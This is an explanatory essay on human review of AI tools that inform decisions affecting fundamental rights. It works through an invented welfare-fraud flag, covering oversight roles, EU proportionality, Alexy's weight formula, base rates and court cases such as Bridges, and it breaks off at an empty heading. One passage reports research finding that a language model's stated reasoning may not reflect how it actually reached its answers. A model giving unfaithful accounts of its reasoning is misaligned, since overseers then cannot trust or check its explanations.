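# Human judgment in AI-assisted decisions that affect fundamental rights

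## What is a person asked to do when an AI tool informs a decision about someone's rights?

Public bodies and companies use AI tools to help decide who receives a benefit, is granted a visa, gets a job interview or stays in custody. Here, an AI tool is any software that produces a score, flag, ranking, recommendation or draft for use in a decision about a person. The tool's output is what it shows about a case. Usually a human reviewer sees the output and then decides.

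In an invented example, a city's welfare office pays a parent of two children 1,100 euros a month. Every night the office's AI tool compares all current claims with tax, bank and address records, gives each claim a fraud-risk score between 0 and 100, and flags every claim above 80. One morning the parent's claim has a score of 87, with two grounds listed: a second adult has registered at the address, and three cash deposits do not match the income the parent declared. The records do not show who the adult is or where the cash came from. The parent's rent is due in six days. By the end of the day, a reviewer must decide whether to suspend payment while the office investigates, keep paying and ask the parent for documents, or dismiss the flag.

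The welfare office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool in its decisions. Many real organisations are in a similar position. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) studied AI tools in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, including tools used to determine eligibility for a disability pension. It concluded from interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many people in the field do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

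### What the screen shows

Outputs differ in how much of the decision they leave to the reviewer. A score such as 87 leaves nearly all of it, at least in principle, because the reviewer has to know what the number measures, how far to trust it and what should follow from it. A flag means that the score crossed a threshold. Somebody in the office set that threshold at 80 rather than 90, perhaps a year ago, and that choice determined how many parents come under suspicion. A reviewer who sees the flag without the score cannot tell whether the claim only just crossed the threshold.

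A ranking compares claims with one another. It may put the parent's claim fourth on today's list, which helps the reviewer decide what to open first, but some claim will come fourth even when none is fraudulent. A recommendation ("suspend payment") names the action, so the reviewer only has to agree or disagree. Software that drafts the letter to the parent supplies reasons as well as a conclusion, and the reviewer has to check whether those reasons are true and whether she would have given them herself.

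The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) how a recommendation can steer the person who receives it. Before the recommendation appears, the software has selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them, and the reviewer sees none of these steps. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. This is weak evidence that they deferred to it, since they may have agreed with it on the merits, but it does show that an outsider can infer little about who really made a decision from the officers' formal right to make it.

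The purpose of an output matters as much as its form. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, distinguishes tools that sort cases for internal handling from tools that mark people as suspects and tools that generate evidence. When millions of European residents applied to stay in the United Kingdom after Brexit, software assigned their applications to caseworkers by difficulty. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has also used software to detect sham marriages by rating couples who wish to marry green or red. Officials call both uses "triage", but Palmiotto objects that the word hides the difference between them, because a couple rated red faces an investigation. The flag on the parent's claim also marks a person as a suspect.

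### Rights and interferences

Fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing, are rights guaranteed by a constitution, a charter or a human rights treaty. A measure that limits one of them is called an interference and needs a justification. A prison sentence, for example, interferes with liberty but may be lawful. An interference becomes a violation if its justification fails. In most cases, that depends on proportionality, the legal test of whether a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim.

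The parent's file involves several rights. Matching his bank records with the address register interferes with his privacy before the reviewer opens the file, and a home inspection to check who lives there would intrude further. Suspending his benefit would affect his right to social security. If a foreign nationality raises the score, equal treatment is also at stake. A fair hearing requires that he can learn the grounds for the decision and answer them, and an effective remedy requires a body that can reverse a wrong suspension in time to help him. Liberty is less likely to be at stake in a welfare office than in a police station, but a welfare office can pass a fraud file to the police.

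Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights placed equality, privacy and effective remedy among the central concerns of its September 2026 report on AI. Crick, a scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, draws attention to the person the decision is about. That person may not know that AI played any part, and can hardly contest its role without knowing about it.

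Deployers sometimes reply that their tool decides nothing. The Home Office said that its visa tool, which sorted applicants into three risk levels using nationality as one factor, only allocated applications. No court tested this defence, because the Home Office gave up the tool in August 2020, before the hearing. Palmiotto rejects the defence with good reason. Couples whom the marriage tool marked red faced interviews, home visits and delays of up to seventy days, and officials interrupted wedding ceremonies to ask about the couple's sex life. An official formally chose each of these steps, and each interfered with the couple's rights whatever the final decision was. The risk assessment in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not make the decisions either, but thousands of families fell into debt after accusations that followed from it, and the authorities took more than a thousand children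 into care.

### Gate and switch

Two welfare offices could give a reviewer the same screen and job title but ask her to do different things. In one office, a parent's payments continue until she suspends them. In the other, the software suspends the payments automatically, and she has five days to lift the suspension. If she is off sick, the parent still gets paid in the first office but not in the second.

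Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two kinds of human involvement. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. They compare her to a gate, and reserve the term "human in the loop" for this arrangement. Her involvement is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. They compare her in this role to a switch, and call her a "human on the loop". They argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has a limited time to veto", which a well-known engineering scale of automation treats as just one step apart.

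A required approval is constitutive however little thought goes into it. A reviewer who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is in the loop every time, even if she would approve whatever the facts were. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish human oversight from merely being in the loop. They treat oversight as a corrective role, in which the overseer must be systematically prepared, able to monitor the system consciously, and in a position to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. An official who reads the monthly figures, notices that flags fall disproportionately on foreign-born parents and takes the tool out of service has overseen it without deciding a single claim. But her intervention comes too late for a parent who lost his payment three weeks earlier, so this kind of oversight cannot replace someone who can act before a decision takes effect. An office can also exercise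 oversight in advance by setting a rule, such as that the tool may never suspend payment to a household with children, and revising it in light of experience.

EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight arrangements for AI tools where the risk to individuals is high, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

The same person can be both gate and overseer, and in a small office she may have to be. Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest in this, since she has to watch critically over a process she takes part in. They propose a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation and a design that reveals disagreements between the reviewer and independent benchmarks.

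We also can't infer from causal position how the reviewer thinks. She may read the bank statements and form a view she could have reached without the tool. Or, after years of working with its risk categories, she may have learned to see claims the way the tool sorts them, so that her judgment would be different without it. Baum and Laux call the first relation complementary and the second hybrid, and acknowledge that the difference is one of degree. A reviewer at the hybrid end is a poor independent check on the tool, even when she overrides it.

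This vocabulary is not settled. In the American law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a "human in the loop" as any individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, regardless of skill and even if that person merely has the power to intervene. They chose this definition because it reflects how lawmakers think, but they call it misleading. It draws attention to the person at the end of the process and away from the people who selected the data, set the threshold at 80 or bought the tool. In the parent's case, a reviewer considers the flag before the suspension, but no person is involved when the tool produces the flag from the records.

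### Nine jobs for one person

Laws and policies that call for human involvement often don't specify the human's role. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and they offer the list as illustrative, not complete. The welfare office examples in the last column are invented.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Repair factual errors, adjust for unusual circumstances, counteract bias | Discovers that the second adult moved out in March |
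| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halts all suspensions after a faulty data import |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Tells the parent which deposits raised the question |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a data record | Hears the parent before deciding |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Signs the suspension and answers for it on appeal |
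| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Appears in the annual report under "human review" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Opens thirty files a day, so that no mass suspension can happen overnight |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human being | Stays on the payroll |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who deal with it | Types the parent's answers into the form |

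Most people think of the human's job as correcting errors, and Crootof and colleagues use an American case to show what can happen when nobody does it. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged those who did not answer, and began to seize their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two figures come from different cases, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, and a procedure that wrongly accuses people 44 per cent of the time is weak support for human review in any event.

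The jobs require different powers and knowledge. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person can correct an error only if she can change the result. A person who has to justify a decision needs insight into the tool but no power over the result, and a person who is there to absorb blame only needs to be present.

Suppose the office gives the parent's claim to a former fraud investigator. She reads bank statements quickly, has authority to dismiss the flag, and may well find out that the deposits are a friend's repayments of a loan. But she has never learned how the tool scores claims, so she cannot tell the parent why the office picked his claim and not his neighbour's. A colleague on the data team could explain that but has no say over payments. The head of department signs all the day's suspensions in one batch. If the parent's suspension turns into a scandal, she is the obvious person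 to blame, although she never saw his file. Crootof and colleagues adopt the term "liability sponge" for someone in her position, who takes on responsibility without any real ability to affect the outcome.

The clerk at the counter is a harder case. He gives the parent twenty minutes and takes him seriously, but he can say only what his screen shows, which is that the claim is under review. Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of the dignity argument. The strong version, which they report without endorsing, holds that contact with a human in itself makes a decision more humane. The weaker version, which they find more palatable, requires the human to do something for the affected person, such as consider circumstances that the tool left out or give the person a way to contest the result. The clerk provides contact but does nothing of this kind for the parent, so he satisfies only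 the strong version.

The jobs can also conflict. A slow reviewer protects the parent from a hasty suspension but prolongs the harm if the software has already stopped his money. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that professions cite error correction to defend their own jobs. If the aim were really to reduce errors, a better tool might work as well as another member of staff.

### What the reviewer has to judge

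The reviewer who decides on the suspension must first judge whether the output is right. She has to find out who the second adult is and where the cash came from. She also has to know what the 87 means. If it means that most claims with similar records were fraudulent, it may be accurate about the group and wrong about this parent. The EU's Court of Justice raised a related worry in Opinion 1/15, on a planned agreement with Canada about air passenger data. As Palmiotto recounts, the Court objected that the automated analysis had a significant margin of error, and that officials could act against passengers without reasons based on their individual circumstances.

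She must then judge whether acting on the output is justified for this person. Suppose the deposits turn out to be 90 euros of undeclared wages, so the flag was right. Stopping 1,100 euros a month to a household with two children, six days before the rent is due, may still be more than the office can justify if a letter and a small deduction would recover the money. A doubtful flag, however, may be reason enough to ask for documents. Better data about the tool's accuracy would help the reviewer with the first judgment but would not settle the second, which depends on how the suspension would affect the parent and his children and what the office would gain.

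## How are a person's rights weighed against the aim of a decision?

Under European law, a judge compares the harm to the parent with the gain to the office only after the measure has passed several other tests. This last step is called balancing. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out the tests. A limitation on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve either a general interest that the Union recognises or the rights of other people. The official explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights prints with *Article 52*, trace the wording to older judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

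The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. A decision about a purely national benefit may therefore fall under the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights instead, but courts applying these ask much the same questions.

### The tests before the weighing

The welfare office first needs a law that permits it to match bank records with the address register, and one that permits it to stop payments on suspicion. A statute that allowed only "digital methods against abuse" would leave the office free to choose whom to screen and how. A court could reject the measure for that reason alone, even if the office had chosen sensibly.

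The measure must then leave the essence of the right intact. *Preserving the essence of fundamental rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* describes how the Court of Justice applied this test in *Schrems I*, a judgment on the transfer of personal data to the United States. The Court struck down a European Commission decision because it deprived the rights to private life and to effective judicial protection of their essence. After such a finding, a court does not weigh the right against the measure's aim. Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, reports that in a case about credit scores, an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court, thought that a complete refusal to explain the score would undermine the essence of the right to data protection. The parent could make a similar argument if the office told him only that "the system" had picked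 out his claim.

The aim is rarely a problem in a fraud case, since preventing benefit fraud serves a general interest. Saving the office money or staff time is a weaker justification. Warthon cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, for the view that a burden on public budgets cannot by itself justify restricting people's data protection rights.

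Suitability and necessity concern the relation between means and end. Robert Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* illustrates both with German cases. A law required falconers to pass a shooting examination to get a licence. The Federal Constitutional Court found this unsuitable because it did nothing for the proper practice of falconry. Few measures contribute so little to their aim. Another law banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court found the ban unnecessary because a label would protect shoppers equally well and burden the makers less.

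Suspending the parent's benefit is suitable, because it stops the loss if he has no right to the money. It is harder to say whether the suspension is necessary. A letter asking who the second adult is and where the cash came from would burden him far less. But if he is defrauding the office, it loses another 1,100 euros while it waits for his answer, so the letter does not protect the money equally well. The office could probably recover an overpayment through later deductions, but this would only reduce the difference. On a strict reading of the test, the suspension is therefore necessary, and the outcome depends on the balancing.

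Some rights cannot be weighed against a decision's aim. Article 4 of the Charter forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with the same meaning and scope as Article 3 of the European Convention. Neither article permits any limitation, so such treatment violates the right whatever its purpose. The ban on slavery is also absolute. This matters when asylum offices use AI tools, because Article 19(2) of the Charter forbids states from sending a person to a country where he faces a serious risk of torture. A reviewer may use an AI tool's output as evidence about whether that risk exists, but once she concludes that it does, she may not weigh it against the state's interest in controlling migration.

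### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing deals with the harm that remains when no milder measure would work as well. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) states the basic rule, the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy measures that importance by how much the competing aim would be harmed if the authority did not act. In the parent's case, the office may weigh against the family only the damage that would follow from paying him for the time being, not the harm of benefit fraud in general.

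Alexy grades the harm on each side as light, moderate or serious. He uses a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic* to show that judges can grade harms nobody can measure. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. It read the first phrase as part of a running joke about people's names at birth, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most and did not justify damages. It found the second phrase seriously humiliating and let the damages for it stand.

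The formula turns these grades into numbers. Light counts as 1, moderate as 2 and serious as 4. Alexy adds two further factors. One is the abstract weight of a right or aim, meaning its rank apart from the facts of the case; the right to life, for example, ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes. García-Yzaguirre, in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, describes it as a priority that other considerations can defeat and that does not depend on how hard the measure hits in the particular case. The other is the reliability of the factual premises, which counts as 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The complete formula is:

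Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here i is the right and j the competing aim. On each side, I is the intensity of the harm, W the abstract weight and R the reliability of the premises. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the authority may act if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, in which the authority may choose.

If the parent's right to social security and the public interest in preventing fraud have equal abstract weight, the two weights cancel out. Losing 1,100 euros six days before the rent is due would do the parent serious harm (4), and that harm is certain (1). Paying a possible fraudster for another month would do moderate damage (2), but the office's only evidence is the flag, which is no more reliable than "not evidently false" (1/4). The result is 8, so the parent keeps his money. A request for documents is a light interference (1) and also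 certain (1). It serves the same moderate interest (2), and does so with certainty (1) if the papers are sure to show who lives in the flat and where the cash came from. The result is 0.5, so the office may send the letter. The table adds two cases in which the reviewer has investigated first. All the grades are illustrations.

| Measure | Harm to the parent | Aim of the office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
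| Suspend on the flag alone | 4 × 1 | 2 × 1/4 | 8: the right prevails |
| Suspend after proof of 90 euros in undeclared wages | 4 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 4: the right prevails |
| Suspend after proof of a large fraud | 4 × 1 | 4 × 1 | 1: the office may choose |
| Ask for documents | 1 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 0.5: the office may act |

In the second row, proof raises the reliability of the office's premise to 1, but the suspension still fails because so little money is at stake. More accurate flags improve only that reliability, which is one of the six factors.

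### Do the numbers mean anything?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that there are no rational standards for weighing, and that judges therefore weigh either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. His objection contains two complaints that need different answers.

One complaint is that the numbers are more precise than the judgments they represent. Light, moderate and serious form an order, but nobody has shown that a serious harm is exactly twice as bad as a moderate one. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by the legal scholar Niels Petersen, takes up this dispute over whether Alexy's scale only ranks harms or comes closer to measuring the distances between them. The choice of numbers can decide a case. Suppose the office wants to withhold a third of the payment, a moderate and certain harm, because it suspects a serious fraud on plausible evidence. Alexy's values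 give 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2), which is 1, so the office may choose. If the same three grades counted as 1, 2 and 3, the result would be 1.33 and the parent would win. If they counted as 1, 3 and 9, it would be 0.67 and the office would win. Suspension on the flag alone fails on all three scales, and the request for documents passes on all three, so the arithmetic is most dependable where the answer was fairly clear without it.

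Alexy concedes much of this. He writes that nobody can measure interferences with rights on a continuous scale, and that lawyers sometimes struggle even to tell a light one from a serious one. Each number, he says, stands for a proposition such as "this interference is serious", and whoever asserts it has to support it with arguments, including moral ones. He chose doubling values because he thinks a right should resist more and more strongly as the interference becomes more serious. On a finer nine-grade scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub scores 256, whereas subtraction on a scale from 1 to 9 would give 8.

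The formula can also reveal an unstated premise. Alexy uses it this way on a judgment that upheld Germany's cannabis ban even though the court considered the legislature's factual assumptions no more than plausible. Plausible assumptions are given a value of 1/2, so the ban passes only if the court saw the interference with personal liberty as moderate at most. The same reasoning applies to the welfare office. If a suspension is serious and the flag is weak evidence, the suspension fails even when the suspected fraud is also serious, because 4 ÷ (4 × 1/4) is 4. An office that suspends on the flag alone and claims to have balanced the interests must therefore believe that the suspension is less serious or that the flag is better evidence, and the parent can ask which it believes and why.

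The other complaint is that rights and public aims are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for a child's security and a city's budget. Alexy replies that judges compare how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly, and that a shared point of view and a scale are enough to make this possible. His reply assumes that a constitution supplies one point of view, which is close to what the critics deny. But the critics have a difficulty too, because the rent is due in six days and an official who refuses to compare the two interests will still either pay the parent or not. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, criticizes both camps but argues that proportionality can survive the objection.

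Warthon reports a further objection, from the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis, that balancing gives rights the same status as public interests and so leads to a "loss of rights". Defenders reply that balancing starts with a presumption in favour of the right. But Alexy's formula contains no such presumption when the abstract weights are equal, since a tie leaves the state free to act. A reviewer does better to use the formula as a list of questions and write down her reasons for each grade than to rely on its result.

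### What the flag adds and what it leaves out

The output bears mainly on one of those questions, the reliability of the premise that this claim is fraudulent. How much it contributes depends on how common fraud is. Suppose 200 of an office's 10,000 claimants, or 2 per cent, commit fraud, and the tool catches 80 per cent of the fraud but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and, because honest claimants are far more numerous, 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. About 25 per cent of its 650 flags are therefore correct.

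The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of fraud from 2 per cent to about 25. But a reviewer who treats "flagged" as "probably fraudulent" will be wrong about three parents in four. If 10 per cent of claimants committed fraud, the same tool would produce 800 right flags and 450 wrong ones, and 64 per cent of its flags would be right. An office that buys a tool with good results elsewhere cannot assume that its flags will be equally reliable at home. (The 25 per cent has nothing to do with the value 1/4 in the formula, which is a label for the weakest grade of evidence and not a probability.)

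In a trial of live facial recognition in Wales, software compared the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The English Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), recorded 290 alerts over roughly a year of deployments, of which only 82 (28 per cent) were correct.

The parent's score of 87 may be stronger evidence than an average flag, since the threshold is 80. The reviewer can know this only if the office has checked how many earlier claims with similar scores turned out to be fraudulent. Even a perfectly calibrated score would not show how much a suspension would harm this family. If two parents both score 87, but one has 6,000 euros in savings and the other would be unable to pay the rent, suspending the second does far more harm. The score also does not show whether the suspected fraud amounts to 90 euros or 9,000. A developer could give the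 tool data on savings and rent, but that would raise the separate question of whether software should do the weighing. The tool in this office has no such data, so the reviewer has to get the facts from the parent.

### Whether to use the tool at all

Before the parent's claim came up, the office had made a larger decision, which was to run the tool on all 10,000 claimants every night. That decision has to be weighed separately, with the 160 frauds the tool finds on one side and, on the other, the privacy of the 9,800 honest people whose records it searches and the trouble it causes the 490 it wrongly flags.

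The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to consider such effects before they use a system, in a fundamental rights impact assessment. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes this as a structured process for evaluating how an AI system may affect rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and due process, and recommends it for every high-risk system. Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, is narrower. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts tools for critical infrastructure. The welfare office would have to carry out an assessment, but an ordinary company that ranks job applicants would not.

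The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the tool, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the tool is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems.

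A deployer can complete every item on this list without considering whether the aim justifies the harm. Article 27 does not require the deployer to give up the tool if the harm is excessive, or to consult the people affected. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the tool's provider carried out.

The assessment for the Welsh trial of facial recognition software began from the wrong premise. South Wales Police used the software on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. If the software found no match for a face, it deleted the face at once. If it found one, an officer compared the two images before anybody approached the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras twice. He was on no watchlist and nobody stopped him, but he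 sued over the interference with his private life. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but he won on three of his five grounds of appeal.

Bridges lost on proportionality. According to its press summary, the Court of Appeal endorsed weighing the technology's actual and expected benefits, which were potentially great, against its impact on Bridges, which was minor. This comparison is open to question because it weighs the benefits of a whole programme against the burden on a single passer-by.

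The use of the software was still unlawful because it lacked an adequate legal basis. The rules contained no clear guidance on where the police could use it or whom they could put on a watchlist, and so left too much to individual officers. The police had also written their data protection impact assessment on the assumption that the software did not infringe the right to private life, which gave them no reason to weigh any interference with that right against their aim. The court held the assessment deficient because of that assumption.

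The last successful ground concerned equality. British public authorities have a duty to consider in advance whether a policy may affect some groups worse than others. The lower court had been impressed by the "human failsafe", a rule that nobody could intervene until two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on a match. The Court of Appeal found this insufficient because the duty applies to how an authority adopts a policy, and checking individual matches later does not fulfil it. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying someone they have never seen before. The check also did not address the complaint itself, which was that the police had never found out whether the software was biased.

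An officer had reviewed the alerts and seen no sign of bias. The court replied that he did not know the sex or ethnic origin of all the people who had walked past without setting off an alert, and nobody can calculate an error rate for a group without knowing its size. The manufacturer refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the police. The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police lost because they had not tried to find out whether it was.

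A Dutch court reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. As Warthon recounts, the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that claimants could not adapt their behaviour to them. The court found that this left people with too little information to check whether objective facts indicated a higher risk of fraud in their case.

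### Why approval of the tool does not settle the parent's case

A finding that a tool is proportionate covers only the interference that was weighed. In Bridges's case, that was a momentary scan followed by deletion. The finding does not extend to the police stopping a man in front of his children because of a false alert. Similarly, a court might approve a nightly comparison of records because it burdens each claimant lightly and uncovers 160 frauds, but stopping a family's benefit is a different interference and needs its own justification.

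The available facts also differ. When the office approves the tool, it knows only averages, for example that about a quarter of the flags will be right and that most families could manage for a month without the benefit. Once the tool has flagged the parent, the reviewer can find out whether the second adult has moved out and whether this family can pay its rent. If she still relies on the averages, she judges him by other people's circumstances. An impact assessment under Article 27 cannot prevent this, because it covers groups and the office completes it before the parent's claim comes up.

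Careful work on single files cannot make up for a failure at the higher level either. Suppose the tool flags honest foreign-born parents twice as often as other honest parents. Even if the reviewer examined every flag thoroughly and dismissed all the wrong ones, these foreign-born parents would still have to account for their bank deposits twice as often, and she could not see that from any single file.

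## Why should a human being do the weighing?

The proportionality test doesn't specify who has to apply it. The welfare office could give the parent's file, his answers and the statute to a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and let it decide whether to stop his payments. The four main arguments for having a human being decide instead concern individual justice, answerability, role reversal and the choice of values.

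### Individual justice

Suppose the second adult at the parent's address is his sister. She has left a violent partner, sleeps in a refuge, and registered at her brother's flat so that her post would not reveal where she is. This explains the registration, but the office's records have no field for it and the tool's designers never thought of it.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can serve it. Applied to the welfare office, the argument runs:

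1. A fair decision takes account of every fact about the person that bears on it.
2. Nobody can list all such facts in advance.
3. A tool with fixed inputs treats two people as alike if they match on those inputs, however much they differ otherwise.
4. A fair decision therefore needs someone who can notice an unlisted fact and judge what it is worth, and only a human being can do that.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes the related complaint that predictive algorithms used in courts base their authority on data about populations, whereas the law has traditionally based its authority on careful evaluation of the individual. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin tried to combine the two approaches in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A trial judge had cited a commercial tool's risk scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because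 independent factors supported it, but said that letting a score determine a sentence would raise doubts about whether the sentence was individualised.

People generalise too, which is a problem for the argument. If the reviewer believes the sister's story, it is partly because letters from refuges have usually turned out to be genuine. A reviewer who did not compare the parent with anyone else could not say what three cash deposits suggest. She might also decide two identical cases differently and have no reason to notice.

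A defender of individual justice can reply that the reviewer may use what she knows about other people as long as she ignores nothing relevant about the person whose case she is reviewing. This ideal is more plausible, but it no longer excludes machines in principle. The office's scoring tool can't read a letter from the refuge because its inputs are fixed, but a language model could. It would take experiments to find out whether the model would give the letter its proper weight.

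### Answerability

An office that stops the parent's payment owes him the actual reasons for its decision, since refuting any others would not help him. He also needs to reply to someone who must consider what he says, can restore the payment if the reasons are unsound, and faces some consequence if she was careless. According to this argument, software can meet neither requirement, so a human being must hold the reasons and defend them.

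Some evidence suggests that a language model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how it reached its answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 assess human rights cases. The model reasoned at length internally before each answer, but OpenAI does not disclose that reasoning. It may return a short summary instead, but half of these summaries were empty in the experiment's simplest setting. The researchers could therefore grade only the final text, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

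But human beings also give reasons that are not their real ones. A reviewer who was offended by the parent's tone can justify the decision with a flawless paragraph about the parent's bank deposits. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by the Chicago law professor Eric Posner, who doubted that an AI system's reasons are its real motivations. He also described a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they make them. If such a gap disqualified a decision-maker, it would disqualify most judges.

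A reviewer can answer for a decision even if she doesn't fully know her own mind, because answerability depends more on commitment than on self-knowledge. When she signs the suspension letter, she vouches that the reasons in it are sufficient. An appeal body can test those reasons, and the next parent with three cash deposits can quote them back to her. This matters even when the reasons on each side are equally good. Posner said of such a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

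The city might object that it can answer for its software as an institution, since a court can order it to pay damages whether or not an official has read the file. That is true, and it limits what the argument proves. The parent needs someone with the authority to hear him and reverse the decision, but that person need not have made it. That person must be available quickly, because the parent's rent is due in six days and damages paid in eighteen months would come too late.

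### Role reversal

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people should do the judging even if machines make no mistakes. In a democracy, they hold, judgment should be a form of self-rule, which requires that those who judge can be judged themselves, under the same procedures and with the same effects. A juror, for example, knows that she could one day be the defendant. Software cannot go to prison or lose its home, so on their view it should not judge people who can.

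Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, answers that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. Suppose a juror's own vulnerability matters because it restrains her from being harsh. A legislature could restrain software by capping the penalties it may impose and having auditors check the results. Role reversal might then be necessary only while human beings do the judging.

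Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, strengthen their case by linking role reversal to mercy. They argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. A programmer could write a rule that reduces every tenth penalty, but hardly anyone would call that mercy. However, if they value role reversal because it makes mercy more likely, they are treating it as a means to an end. Ebrahimi Afrouzi can then ask whether human judges are merciful often enough to justify their other failings.

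The argument also fits its main example, a criminal court, better than it fits a welfare office. The parent is claiming money he may be entitled to and a proportionality test the law already grants him, rather than asking for mercy. The reviewer has a secure salary and will probably never apply for the benefit. She legally could, and perhaps role reversal requires only that, but such a remote possibility is unlikely to make her feel much sympathy for him.

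### The choice of values

Even if the office knew the exact risk of fraud, it could not tell from that alone whether it may stop the parent's money. It would also have to decide how much a child's secure home counts against public funds, which no observation can settle. That choice binds the public, so someone with public authority should make it, and neither the software nor the company that sells it has that authority.

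The city council could make the choice in advance by resolving that the office may suspend payments to a household with children only if the chance of fraud exceeds 80 per cent and the sum at stake exceeds 5,000 euros. Software could then apply the rule to every claim. Or a model could learn from thousands of judgments how much weight courts have given to a family's home. A machine can predict this because it is a fact about courts.

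A system that learns from past judgments only copies choices that other people made, though, and somebody must still choose which judgments it imitates. An office that bought a general-purpose language model might not notice that it was making such a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment with 158,388 answers from five AI systems to the classic question of whether a party should break a contract when a better deal comes along and it can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Newer models may answer differently, but an office that changed supplier could evidently also change the legal philosophy behind its decisions.

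Models also seem to have fairly stable leanings about when a state may limit rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested them on scenarios based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on others based on 14 corresponding articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The models' patterns of endorsing limitations were consistent across both sets of scenarios.

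These arguments are compatible with the proposal that the council should set the rule. The argument from value choice shows that people with authority must decide how much a right counts, but not that they must decide it again for every parent, unless a case arises that the rule did not foresee. The sister in the refuge is such a case, but there the reason for human judgment comes from the argument from individual justice.

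### The case against human judgment

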